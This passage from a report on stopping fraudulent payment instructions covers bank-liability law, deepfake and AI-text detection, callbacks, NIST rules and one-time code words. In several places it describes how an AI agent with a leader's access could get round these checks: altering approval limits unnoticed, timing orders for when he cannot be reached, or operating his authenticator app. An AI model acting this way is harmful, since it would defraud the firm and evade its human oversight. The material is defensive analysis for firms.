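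Changes to the checking rules belong in the critical class because whoever controls the rules can remove the checks. Suppose a chief executive may approve payments of up to €500,000 alone. A message in his name asks the finance department to raise the limit to €5 million, and a week later another orders a payment of €2 million. If nobody verified the first message, the payment falls within the new limit and staff have no reason to question his authority to order it.

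Few such changes look like policy changes. Someone might replace the telephone number on file for callbacks, add a name to the list of approvers, exempt one subsidiary, give an AI agent a higher spending limit or switch off a log. Any of these can weaken a later check, and an AI agent with administrator rights could make several of them without sending anyone a message.

For every change of this kind, a firm can require approval from two people who gain no power from it. It can also delay each change by a few days and notify everyone who relies on the rule, which gives a leader time to object to a change he never requested. Finally, it can keep some limits outside its own systems, for example at its bank, where a person or program that has taken over the firm's network can't alter them alone.

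### Who bears the loss in the United States

The checks a firm agrees on with its bank also help decide who pays for a forged order. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted, governs business wire transfers. Under Article 4A, the bank normally bears the loss if it carries out a payment order that the customer never authorized.

Section 4A-202 lets the bank shift that loss to the customer. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025). The bank and the customer must have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure for verifying orders. The bank must also prove that it accepted the order in good faith, followed the procedure and obeyed any restrictions the customer had placed on payments. The order then binds the customer "whether or not authorized."

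Courts decide whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable by looking at the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers do. According to the official comments on section 4A-203, the procedure must be reasonable for that customer and bank, but it does not have to be the best available. A customer that refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees on the record to be bound under a riskier one takes on the risk.

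*Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Wollman, 2014), a federal appeals court ruling, concerns the theft of $440,000 from a Missouri company that held money for people buying property. The company's bank protected online transfers with passwords and with software that recognized each employee's computer. It also offered daily transfer limits and dual control, under which a second employee had to approve each payment from a separate login. Choice declined both and signed a waiver for dual control. In November 2009, after a warning about fraud, Choice asked whether the bank could limit transfers to foreign banks. The bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign transfers and again recommended dual control, which Choice again declined. Four months later, a thief used a virus to steal an employee's password, imitated her computer and sent the money to Cyprus.

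The court left the loss with Choice. It treated the November email as a question, not an instruction, so the bank had no restriction to obey. A firm that wants its bank to enforce a limit therefore has to agree on the limit explicitly. Choice also could not complain that the bank's staff had overlooked an odd memo line, "invoice:equipment", on a payment from a company with little use for equipment, because those employees only routed orders that had already passed the security procedure.

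The court thought dual control would have helped because two employees of one company would seldom fall for the same malicious email. That assumption is fair for emails sent to thousands of strangers but weaker against thieves who study one firm, as the two men at Fideuram found. But dual control would also have left the forged order in a queue, where the second employee could have seen a payment that nobody had requested.

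Article 4A gives less protection to a firm whose own staff were deceived. An employee with the power to send payments authorizes the order even if an impostor tricked him into sending it, so the firm will usually bear the loss. The firm would probably also bear the loss if an AI agent sent an order with the firm's real credentials, since the order would satisfy the agreed procedure.

### When an English bank must question a real signatory

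English courts have dealt with fraudulent orders from people who were authorized to sign. A bank must ordinarily carry out its customer's orders promptly, without judging whether they are wise. But if it has reasonable grounds for believing that someone who signs for a customer is trying to defraud that customer, the *Quincecare duty* requires it to hold the payment and make inquiries.

The first customer to win a claim for breach of this duty was Singularis, a Cayman Islands company that managed the wealth of a businessman, Maan Al Sanea. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Singularis Holdings Ltd (In Official Liquidation)* (2019) describes him as its chairman and sole shareholder, with sole signing power over its bank accounts. In June 2009 the investment bank Daiwa paid out, on Al Sanea's orders, the $204 million it held for Singularis, which left the company unable to pay its creditors.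 Reynolds, Broke and colleagues (2019), in *UK Supreme Court upholds first successful claim for breach of the “Quincecare” duty*, add that the money went in eight payments to companies in his own group, when the group's financial troubles were already well known. The trial judge found "many obvious, even glaring" signs of fraud.

Al Sanea had decided on the orders and sent them, and they arrived unchanged. But he had no mandate for them, because his power to sign for the company did not include stealing from it. Daiwa argued that Singularis was in effect a one-man company, so his fraud was the company's own. The court rejected this because the duty exists to protect companies from people they trust. It upheld the award against Daiwa, reduced by 25 percent because Al Sanea and the other directors, who had left everything to him, were also at fault.

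Four years later the court decided that the duty does not protect a customer who gives the order herself after being tricked. Fiona Philipp and her husband lost £700,000 to criminals who persuaded them to move it to supposedly safe accounts in the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), Barclays telephoned her before each of the two payments, and each time she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. Lord Leggatt, who gave the judgment, reasoned that a wish based on a lie is still a real wish, so her orders were valid and the bank had to carry them out.

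By the same reasoning, if an impostor deceives an honest chairman into ordering a payment that he has the power to make, his order to the bank is still valid. The same is true of a chief executive who acts on false information from an AI assistant. English law therefore offers little protection when a leader makes a decision based on false information. A bank could agree in its contract to question such orders, but Barclays' standard terms contained no such promise.

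Even when a signatory is dishonest, the bank has to inquire only if it knows something that calls for inquiry. Bergson (2026), in *Tacking fraud*, argues that there is no general duty to investigate, and cites Giwa v JNFX, a 2025 Court of Appeal decision that took the same view of other people who deal with an agent. Whether the bank knows enough depends on the facts. The Quincecare judgment mentioned the customer's standing, the bank's knowledge of the signatory, the amount, the need for speed, unusual features and the means available for checking. Bergson notes that judges in a related area of law have required inquiries when there is a "serious possibility" of wrongdoing, even if it is not probable.

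A recent case shows how hard the outcome is to predict. *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors* (Foxton, 2026) describes fraudsters who used a stolen identity to set up a company and open accounts for it at Moorwand, an electronic money firm. A Moorwand employee had written of one of their documents, "It looks fake." The fraudsters then emptied the account of £160,000 that two investors had paid in. The trial judge found that Moorwand had no reason to suspect that anyone was stealing from the company, a High Court judge disagreed, and in July 2026 the Court of Appeal restored the first decision. Foxton added that he would have seen no basis for overturning the High Court judge's conclusion if that judge had been deciding the question afresh instead of reviewing an earlier finding. CMS's *Moorwand Ltd v Hamblin & Ors* puts the legal costs at around £1 million.

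The Court of Appeal left open how the duty applies when a computer carries out an order without human involvement. If nobody at the bank sees the order, it is unclear whose suspicion could trigger an inquiry.

A duty to check only suspicious orders may suit a bank that handles vast numbers of them. It is not enough inside a firm, because an order that needs checking may not seem suspicious. The treasury head at Fideuram received his order from the real chairman and had been told to expect it. Staff should therefore check critical instructions every time, and check others when there are warning signs.

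### The right to delay and refuse

A warning does little unless someone is responsible for acting on it. A few days before the Singularis payments, Daiwa's head of compliance told staff that any requests from the company "must be properly authorised and be appropriate." Shoosmiths' *Supreme Court denies attribution defence to Quincecare liability* reports that employees processed the payments without making inquiries, which the trial judge attributed to "a dysfunctional structure."

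Barclays's written terms allowed it to decline a payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud. After a tip from the police, it used this right to block a third transfer of £250,000 that Mrs Philipp had ordered. She tried to persuade the bank to send the money by falsely claiming that she and her husband would lose a contract unless it went at once. A false claim of urgency can therefore come from the real customer. Lord Leggatt observed that without the written term, she might have been able to sue the bank if its refusal had caused her a loss. He also pointed out that having a right to refuse a payment does not oblige the bank to refuse it.

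An employee who holds up a chief executive's order faces a similar risk, because she may damage her career even if she is right. The firm can protect her by giving all staff a written right to delay any instruction while they check it, and a duty to refuse any critical instruction that hasn't passed its check. Only someone who doesn't report to the sender should be able to lift the hold. This might be a head of risk who answers to the board, provided the board is more active than the directors of Singularis were.

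The firm also has to accept that most delays will turn out to be unnecessary. If staff hold 200 instructions for checking in a year and catch all four false ones, the other 196 were genuine. Employees who are reprimanded every time they delay a genuine instruction will soon stop holding any.

Staff also need to know when to object to an order that has passed its checks. An Australian judge, whom Lord Leggatt quotes, gave the example of a security officer told to deliver the week's wages to the paymaster. The officer shouldn't hand them over if he learns that the paymaster plans to steal them. The judge's test for banks was whether the account holders would still want the order carried out if they knew what the bank knew. Lord Leggatt did not decide whether this is the law in England, but it works well as guidance for employees. An employee who discovers that a supplier doesn't exist can tell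 the chief executive and ask whether he still wants to pay. If he does, the employee can ask whether he has the authority to.

### Slower work and offended leaders

People usually object that these checks slow work down and insult the people in charge. Choice Escrow turned down dual control partly because one person was often alone in the office. The court answered that the two approvals need not happen together, since one employee could enter a payment in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon. The company generally knew its closing dates in advance and could have authorized more employees if it needed to move faster.

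Most organizations could give a similar answer about most of their critical instructions. Critical instructions are also a small part of the total. If 1,000 of the illustrative firm's 20,000 instructions are critical, checking them at $20 each costs $20,000 a year, and dual approval would add to that.

In an emergency, waiting for confirmation may do more harm than obeying a false order. An order to disconnect a server that intruders are using, for example, may be too urgent to wait an hour. The firm can list such cases in advance and let staff act first and check immediately afterwards, as long as they can reverse the action. This exception should not cover emergency payments, because those are what impostors ask for.

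A chief executive may well take offense if staff call him back only when they doubt him. If they call about every critical instruction, a call is no sign of distrust. He can help by announcing the rule himself and thanking the first person who delays one of his orders. If he loses his temper instead, staff will be reluctant to question the next order in his name, including one from an impostor.

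## Judging whether a voice, video or message was made by a machine

A callback takes time and may annoy the chief executive, so staff may prefer to judge the message itself. They can listen for something odd in the voice, or let software score the recording. Both methods test only whether a machine produced the voice, picture or words. The result is some evidence of who sent the message, because a cloned voice suggests an impostor, but such a test would not have helped with the order that Fideuram's chairman gave in his own voice.

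### What people can hear and see

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 US residents from two recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker, without mentioning that some voices were synthetic. The typical listener judged a real voice and its clone to be the same speaker 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for two real people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, where guessing would score 50 percent.

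The first task is closer to what a finance officer faces, since she is probably wondering whether the caller sounds like her chief executive, not whether the voice is synthetic. But the listeners had never met the speakers, and the clips averaged about five seconds. Staff who know a leader well may do better, as they did at Wiz.

Most earlier experiments reached similar results. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts many of them between 60 and 80 percent, which gives no reason to think the Barrington figures are unusual. The largest study used an online game in which 1,768 players judged clips from 138 voice systems. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, report that players recognized 71.2 percent of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9 percent in a smaller version of the game in 2021. Players recognized only 61.3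 percent of the fakes made with commercial services, which a thief can easily buy.

Players' accuracy at recognizing real speech fell from 72.7 percent in 2021 to 64.1 percent, which Müller and Choong attribute to growing distrust of recordings in general. The two games used different recordings, which may explain part of the drop. But if distrust is the cause, warning staff about voice clones could make them doubt more genuine calls without catching more fake ones.

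Practice helps a little. Players who saw the right answer after every clip improved from 67 percent correct in their first five rounds to 71 percent after fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not improve their judgments.

The worst result comes from a small experiment with scam calls, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026). People and AI voices read the same scripts, and 22 listeners were right only 37.5 percent of the time. The experiment used two human speakers and two generic AI voices, so a few odd recordings could explain a score below chance. The listeners' reasons are more informative than the score. Many took pauses and filler words such as "um" as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same hesitations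 into the scripts for both.

People are no better at judging the newest video. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second muted clips of one person speaking. They recognized 52.6 percent of the fakes and 76.0 percent of the real videos. One generator built each clip from the first frame of a real video. Viewers called only 25.2 percent of these clips fake, compared with 24.0 percent of the real videos, so they apparently could not tell the two apart.

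These results apply better to a recorded message than to a live meeting. The freely available generators in the study took 3 to 33 minutes on a powerful chip to make each five-second clip. An impostor on a live call needs faster software, such as a program that swaps or animates a face. The same viewers recognized about 70 to 75 percent of fakes in two older collections made with such methods.

### How detection software works and why it ages

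Developers train detection software on many clips labeled real or fake. The software learns to recognize traces that generators leave, such as unusual patterns in certain sound frequencies or flicker between video frames. It gives each new clip a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips.

Researchers use two measures to compare detectors without settling on one threshold. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the software misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real clip. A coin toss would score 50 percent on either measure, while a good detector has a low equal error rate and a high AUC.

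New generators leave different traces, so detectors built for older ones can miss their fakes. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, built a detector with an AUC above 99.8 percent on deepfakes from the time it was built. The share of fakes it caught dropped by more than 30 percent on those made with techniques from six months later. Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, ran eight existing audio detectors, without retraining them, on speech from ten recent voice systems. The best had an equal error rate of 29 percent, and five did about as badly as guessing or worse.

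Retraining can fix some of this. Shykula and colleagues took the best of nine video detectors and retrained it on clips from one newer generator. Its AUC rose above 93 percent on three commercial generators it had not been trained on, but stayed near 70 percent on a fourth. Retraining on clips from a different generator hardly changed the average score, and using another lowered it. So a vendor can't assume that an update for one new generator will cover the rest.

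Telephone and meeting software can also make synthetic speech harder to detect. They compress sound by discarding detail that listeners barely notice, and the traces of synthesis may be in that detail. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured an equal error rate of 9.5 percent for one detector under matching conditions and 23.5 percent after telephone-style compression. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's error on one collection rose from about 8 to 25 percent under the heaviest conventional compression, but hardly changed under light compression.

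Poor audio quality can make software worse or better at detecting machine-made voices. In Sharma and Wang's tests, MP3 compression raised the best detector's error from 26.7 to 48.4 percent, while loud white noise lowered it to 17.4 percent. A firm can't predict such effects from a vendor's general score, so it should test the software on recordings from its own telephone system.

### Laboratory scores and material from real circulation

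Laboratory collections of fakes tend to come from a few known generators. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) instead tested detectors on suspicious videos, recordings and images that users of social media and a detection website had flagged during 2024. One freely available audio detector scored a nearly perfect AUC on its original test but only 43 percent on this material. Commercial products did better, with a best accuracy of 78 percent on video and 89 percent on audio. The audio figure may be inflated, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

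Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, later tested detection tools on political images and videos that had circulated up to September 2025. The best commercial tool classified 93.5 percent of images correctly. On video, three commercial tools were right between 44.5 and 77.3 percent of the time. So many of the videos were fake that labeling all of them fake would have been more accurate than using any of the three tools.

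Audio detection products may have improved a great deal since then. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's own paper, cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which 13 systems scored above 95 percent. Products that vendors keep retraining should beat the older detectors that Sharma and Wang tested, so both results can be right. But a high score can also come from shortcuts. If the fake clips in a collection start with a different length of silence than the real ones, software can tell them apart without learning anything about synthesis. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the apparent progress in detection to such shortcuts.

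### Asking the caller to do something difficult

Staff can ask a caller to do something that a voice generator reproduces badly, such as whispering or talking with a hand cupped over the mouth. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) describes such a test for telephone calls. Software checks whether the response sounds distorted and whether the caller did the task. It also compares the voice before and during the task, to catch an impostor who briefly switches off the voice converter and answers in his own voice.

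*Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (Guo, Wang and Lyu, 2022) proposes showing a pattern on the caller's screen and looking for its reflection in the caller's eyes. The paper evaluates the method mainly through simulations.

*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed measurements for voice, based on recordings of 100 people doing 20 kinds of task and 1.6 million fake versions. On ordinary speech, the detection software had an AUC of 56 percent, barely better than guessing. With the ten best tasks, its AUC rose to 88.7 percent. On a harder selection of clips, people judging alone were right 72.6 percent of the time and the software 87.7 percent. When people decided but let the software settle the cases they were unsure about, accuracy was 84.5 percent, better than people alone but still below the software alone.

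It is unclear how long such tests will keep working. *DF-Captcha* (2022) argued that defenders had the advantage because it is easier to invent a new challenge than to build a better generator. But Mittal and colleagues reported that six of the nine challenges in *Deepfake CAPTCHA* no longer worked against a newer voice converter, only about a year after that paper appeared. Their own results are from 2024 and may also be outdated. Defenders can keep adding challenges, but someone has to keep testing them against new generators.

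Passing the test also doesn't prove that the caller is the leader, because a good human mimic could pass it too. A personal question like the one at Ferrari would work better against a mimic. The employee also has to be willing to ask for the test. *Discussion Paper* (2023) points out that people may go along with a call that software has flagged if the caller seems to be their angry boss. An employee who can't bring herself to call the chief executive back is unlikely to ask him to take a test.

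### Written messages

Text gives a detector much less evidence than sound or video. Some AI-text detectors measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose likely words, and others learn the difference from labeled examples. Neither method works well on a two-line payment order, because the message has few words to measure and routine business prose is predictable whoever writes it. A thief can also reword the message to avoid detection, or ask another AI system to do it.

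A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI system adds as it writes. In one common design, the system uses a secret key to split its vocabulary in half before each word and then favors words from one half. Anyone with the key can count the favored words. Ordinary text of *n* words should contain about *n*/2 of them, so the count *g* gives a score of

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

If a 400-word memo contains 250 words that the watermark favors, where chance would give about 200 with a standard deviation of 10, then *z* is (250 − 200) ÷ 10, or 5. Fewer than one in a million unwatermarked memos of that length would score that high. A 25-word payment order with 16 favored words has a similar proportion, but its *z* is only 1.4, and about one in nine unwatermarked messages of that length would contain at least that many. A thief can also choose a system that adds no watermark,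 so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the message.

The firm might instead compare a message with the leader's earlier writing. Software can count habits that people rarely notice in themselves, such as how often they use "which" or where they put commas. This could expose a crude forgery, but it needs more text than most instructions contain, and assistants may have written many of the leader's past emails. A language model can also learn these habits from the same emails. A thief who has broken into the leader's mailbox has as many examples as the firm does, and an AI agent working from that mailbox may have written some of them.

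Even a correct finding that AI wrote a message is weak evidence that the message is false, because leaders also use AI to draft genuine ones. The chief executive may have decided on a payment, asked an AI assistant to write the order, read the draft and sent it. All four questions then have good answers. Suppose AI drafts 60 percent of genuine instructions and 95 percent of false ones. In the firm from the previous section, where 4 of 20,000 instructions are false, a positive result from a perfect AI-text detector would raise the probability that a message is false from 1 in 5,000 to only about 1 in 3,200. A clone of the leader's voice is stronger evidence because few leaders use one, although some firms have official AI versions of their executives.

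### A thousand false alarms

Detectors of voices and video also run into the low base rate. Suppose the same firm could run all 20,000 instructions through software that catches 90 percent of false ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones. It would catch 4 × 0.9, or 3.6, false instructions a year on average. It would also flag 19,996 × 0.05, or about 1,000, genuine ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is

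3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 999.8) ≈ 0.36 percent

or about 1 in 280. Staff would get about four alarms every working day and a correct one every three or four months. The vendor could still truthfully call the software 95 percent accurate. A device that never raised an alarm would be 99.98 percent accurate.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give a similar example with 100,000 interactions, 100 of which are attacks. If a defense stops 90 percent of attacks and interrupts 1 percent of legitimate interactions, only 8.3 percent of the interactions it stops are attacks. If it interrupts 0.1 percent of legitimate interactions, that share rises to 47.4 percent. They recommend concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where a larger share of interactions may be attacks.

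The table applies both ideas to the illustrative firm. It also includes software that performs like the best detector in Sharma and Wang's tests, missing 29 percent of fakes and wrongly flagging 29 percent of genuine items. The fourth row covers only the 1,000 urgent and secret instructions from the previous section, which include all four false ones.

| Instructions screened | False ones caught | Genuine ones flagged | False alarms a year | Real finds a year | Chance that an alarm is correct |
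|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 90% | 5% | 1,000 | 3.6 | 1 in 280 |
| All 20,000 | 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 250 |
| All 20,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 20 | 3.6 | 1 in 7 |
| 1,000 urgent and secret | 90% | 5% | 50 | 3.6 | 1 in 15 |
| All 20,000 | 71% | 29% | 5,800 | 2.8 | 1 in 2,000 |

Improving a detector until it catches every false instruction hardly helps, because it still raises just as many false alarms. A firm comparing products should therefore look first at how often each one flags genuine calls. Employees who judge by ear have the same problem. In Müller and Choong's game, players called 36 percent of real speech fake, but half of the clips were fake and the players were looking for them. Staff at work expect calls to be genuine, so they would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more clones.

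### Using an alarm to trigger a check

An alarm that is wrong 279 times out of 280 can still justify a phone call to check an order, though it is a poor reason to refuse one. At $20 a check, following up every alarm would cost the firm about $20,000 a year, compared with $400,000 for checking every instruction. If the check again catches 90 percent of false instructions, following up only the alarms pays for itself whenever the possible loss exceeds about $6,200, compared with $111,000 for checking every instruction. With the weaker software in the last row, the threshold would be about $45,000.

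Staff should use detection software only to add checks. If they could skip the callback on a critical instruction whenever the software raised no alarm, a thief could test versions of a forgery on commercial detectors until one passed. The 90 percent figure also assumes that every false instruction contains synthetic material, but an order from a leader who has been deceived contains none.

A warning also has to arrive in time. Ho and colleagues propose measuring the time between a defense's intervention and the moment the recipient can complete the requested action. They also suggest that software offer an employee an easy way to verify the caller, such as a callback, instead of showing a confidence score during the call. A late warning can still limit the damage when a fraud takes several steps. At Arup, a warning after the first of the 15 transfers could have saved most of the money.

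Detectors are more useful after a suspected fraud, when the base rate of fakes is much higher. If investigators think a recording is as likely to be fake as real, an alarm from the same software raises the probability that it is fake to about 95 percent. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 10 percent. Investigators also have time to run several detectors and to look for the original footage used to make the fake. Chandra and colleagues relied heavily on tracing clips to their sources when they labeled their collection, and second opinions on a sample of the labels matched them more than 90 percent of the time.

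Checking whether a recording is genuine can also protect staff. A chief executive who regrets an order might claim that the voice on the call was a deepfake, and the employee who followed the order would need evidence that the voice was real. Where the law allows recording, the firm should keep the original file, because each compressed copy may lose some of the traces that investigators need.

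## Confirming an instruction through a second channel

With a callback, staff don't have to judge whether a voice is real. However convincing an impostor's call is, a finance officer who dials the number on file should reach the chief executive's phone. The callback works only if the sender of the instruction has no say in whom she contacts or how.

### Making the call

Suppose again that the officer has received an order to pay €2 million to a new supplier. She can check it in six steps:

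1. End the contact. She hangs up, or leaves the email unanswered, and doesn't let the caller transfer her to anyone.
2. Find the chief executive's number in a record that the sender cannot edit.
3. Dial it and reach him in person. If someone rings back claiming to be him, she hangs up and dials again, because callers can fake the number that her phone displays.
4. Ask what payments he has ordered, and let him state the amount and the payee before she mentions either.
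5. Log the time, the number she dialed, who answered and what he said.
6. Pass the original order to a second approver who has heard nothing about it from her.

People get the second step wrong even when they try to be careful. The Association for Financial Professionals, a US trade body, reports one such case in its yearly survey of company treasury staff (AFP, 2026). Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details to a company, and its accounts staff confirmed them by calling the number in the email. The company kept its money by luck. Its system failed to update the details properly, and when it later sent a wire to the fraudster's account, the account couldn't accept wires.

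A phone number from the company directory may be no safer than the email it is used to check. If the chief executive can update his own entry with his email password, so can a thief or an AI agent with access to his account. The number should come from a list that someone else maintains, or from a printed copy.

The fourth step uses an open question because a busy chief executive may say yes to "Did you order €2 million for the new supplier?" without listening. If an impostor has answered the phone, the yes-or-no question also tells him what to confirm. The chief executive probably won't know the account number by heart, so the officer reads it out afterwards for him to check against his own copy of the contract.

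If an employee can't reach the leader named on a payment order, she holds the payment until she can. An AI agent that can see his calendar could send the order just as his flight takes off, when he is hard to reach.

The log can matter in court. Proskauer's *California court holds defendants liable for fraudulent wire transfer* describes a ruling on who should bear the loss from a diverted payment. Courts have considered, among other factors, whether the payer called to confirm the instructions, particularly when they differed from earlier ones.

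The firm also has to arrange callbacks with its bank, since a thief can contact the bank directly. Hurley (2026) reports that the insurer Coalition has seen clients ask their bank about missing money and learn that the bank had received authorization by email or telephone from someone posing as them. An incoming call doesn't count as a callback, so the firm should give the bank a list of names and numbers and ask it to call them for confirmation.

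### Giving the second approver something new to check

Dual approval adds little if both people look at the same document. Another company in the AFP survey received false invoices from a supplier's real mailbox, which a scammer had taken over. The invoices went through every normal approval step, presumably because they looked convincing and came from the right address.

The second approver should check a different fact from the first. If the first approver has asked the chief executive about the order, the second can call the supplier at the number in the signed contract, or ask the legal department whether a contract exists. A second call to the chief executive would guard against a careless or dishonest first approver, but it would mostly repeat the same check.

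A rota can determine the second approver, so that the sender can't choose her. She should use her own login and her own device, because an AI agent in control of the officer's computer could otherwise give both approvals. She should say whether anyone has already contacted her about the deal, and if so, report the contact and hand the order to someone else. At Fideuram, the impostors had prepared the head of treasury before the chairman spoke to him.

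### What US agencies advise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed rules for second channels in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The rules cover logging in to online services, so they don't govern a finance officer's phone call, but much of the reasoning applies to such calls too.

NIST's version of an out-of-band check uses a physical device, usually a phone, that the user controls and the service can contact separately. The service may send a random code to the phone for the user to type into the login page, or show the code on the login page for the user to type or scan into the phone. The code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes. NIST also caps wrong guesses, normally at 100 in a row, so someone guessing at random has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding.

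NIST no longer allows a method in which users compare codes on two screens and tap to approve. Some users approved without comparing the codes, and attackers exploited this by sending repeated requests until a tired user approved one to make them stop. A chief executive makes the same mistake by answering "yes, yes" to the officer's questions without checking the details.

NIST does not accept email as a second channel because a thief may need only a password to read it, and can sometimes intercept or reroute it. NIST allows telephone calls and text messages, but *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, lists the public telephone network as the only "restricted" method. A service that uses it must offer users an alternative, warn them of the risks and plan for when NIST stops accepting it. The service should also look for warning signs such as a recent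 change of SIM card, since a thief who gets a phone company to move a number to his own SIM will receive the calls.

According to NIST's *Change Log*, the 2025 revision lifted a ban on internet telephone numbers and prohibited identifying people by comparing their voices. The prohibition makes sense for callbacks too, because the officer's confidence should come from the number she dialed rather than the voice that answers.

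These codes don't protect someone who gives one away, because an impostor can then enter it. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who asked for a code that let them sync their device with the victim's contact list. The FBI advises people never to give a code to anyone by email or message, and to find an official's number independently and call it. If someone they know writes from a new number or app, the FBI tells them to confirm the change through a channel they have already verified.

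The same alert includes advice to listen closely to tone and word choice, and a warning that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. The listening experiments in the previous section suggest that listening for these cues is the weakest part of the advice.

### Comparing the methods

An AI agent that works for a leader may have access to his mail, calendar and meeting recordings, and so may a thief who has broken into his accounts. The table shows how much that access would help either of them get past each method.

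| Method | What the AI could already know or do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone call to a number on file | Knows his number, his voice and when he can't answer | Control of his phone or his number |
| Authenticator app | Knows when he is likely to be distracted; can read any code his phone copies to his computer | Control of the registered device |
| Secure messenger | Can imitate his style; can read and send messages if he has linked the app to his computer | A device that is signed in to his account |
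| Shared code phrase | Knows the phrase if anyone has typed it or said it in a recorded meeting | A phrase kept only on paper or in memory |
| Personal question | Knows most facts about his work and travel, and many about his family | The content of an unrecorded conversation |
| Meeting in person | Knows the time and place; can move or cancel the meeting | A human accomplice who could pass for him |

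The telephone is a sensible default because nearly everyone has one. But if a chief executive forwards his calls to an AI assistant, the officer may confirm the order with the system that sent it, so the number on file should be one that only the chief executive answers.

An authenticator app can strengthen a confirmation call. While the leader is on the line, the payment system shows the officer a fresh code, she reads it out, and he types it into the app on his registered phone. She then knows that someone who can hear her also has that phone. NIST allows both channels to end on the same device, provided the device doesn't pass information between them without the user taking part. An AI agent that can read the screen and operate the apps breaks that condition. A security device that requires somebody to press a button is harder for software to use alone.

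Secure messengers encrypt messages so that only the devices at each end can read them. This stops anyone in between from changing an order, but encryption doesn't show who typed the order. The impostors in the FBI's alert asked their targets to move to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp almost immediately, so the officer should be wary of an invitation to a "more secure" app. She can use a conversation that she and the chief executive set up face to face.

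A personal question like the one at Ferrari works best if it concerns something two people said to each other with no phone or AI note-taker listening. Such questions run out, because saying an answer on a call exposes it. The real leader may also have forgotten the answer. NIST forbids security questions such as the name of a first pet, but only in its rules on passwords.

Meeting in person rules out a deepfake. Few organizations could hold a meeting for every critical instruction, but they could hold one when two people first exchange the numbers, keys or codes that later checks will depend on.

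### Short authentication strings and code words

A *short authentication string* is a pair of words, or a few digits, that two people read to each other to check whether anyone is intercepting their encrypted call. When the call begins, their phones agree on a secret key. An interceptor can listen in or alter what they say only by agreeing on one key with the officer's phone and another with the chief executive's.

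Each phone turns its key into two words from a list of 1,000, such as "copper lantern." If the phones share a key, they show the same two words. An interceptor would leave them with different keys, and since there are 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, possible pairs, the chance that the words still match is one in a million.

That figure assumes he gets only one guess per call. Without a safeguard, a computer could try keys for a few minutes until it found two that produced the same words. To prevent this, one phone first sends a *commitment*, a code that fixes its contribution to the key without revealing it. The interceptor then has to fix his own contributions before he can see what words will result. He would need about 10,000 calls to have even a 1 percent chance of success, and the officer would see mismatched words on nearly all of them.

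Someone who overhears "copper lantern" can't use it later, because the next call will use different words. If the chief executive uses the same code word every time, anyone who overhears it can use it the next day. Software that records and transcribes meetings makes this more likely.

A code word has the advantage of giving some evidence of who is speaking, whereas matching strings show only that nobody is intercepting the call. If the officer has called an impostor, the strings still match because the two phones share a key. An interceptor with a fast voice clone might also make the strings seem to match by replacing the words as the real chief executive reads them out. Comparing strings once in person avoids both problems if the phones then remember each other's keys and warn of any change.

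A firm can make code words much safer by using each one only once. The officer and the chief executive would each keep a printed card of random codes, handed over in person, and the chief executive would read out the next unused code whenever the officer called him back. Someone who overheard it would learn only a code that no longer works. NIST's rules for *look-up secrets* cover printed lists like these. An AI agent with access to the chief executive's mail couldn't read the paper card, but it might find the codes if he had photographed the card.

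### When two channels share a weakness

A second channel helps only if whoever controls the first doesn't also control the second. Suppose the chief executive's email and chat accounts each have a 1 in 100 chance of being controlled by a thief. If the two risks are independent, the chance that thieves control both accounts is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that both accounts depend on one login system, and that there is a 1 in 200 chance that a thief controls it. If each account's total risk is still 1 in 100, the chance of losing it in some other way is 1 in 199. The chance that a thief controls both is then

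1/200 + (199/200) × (1/199)² = 1/199

or about 50 times higher than with independent channels.

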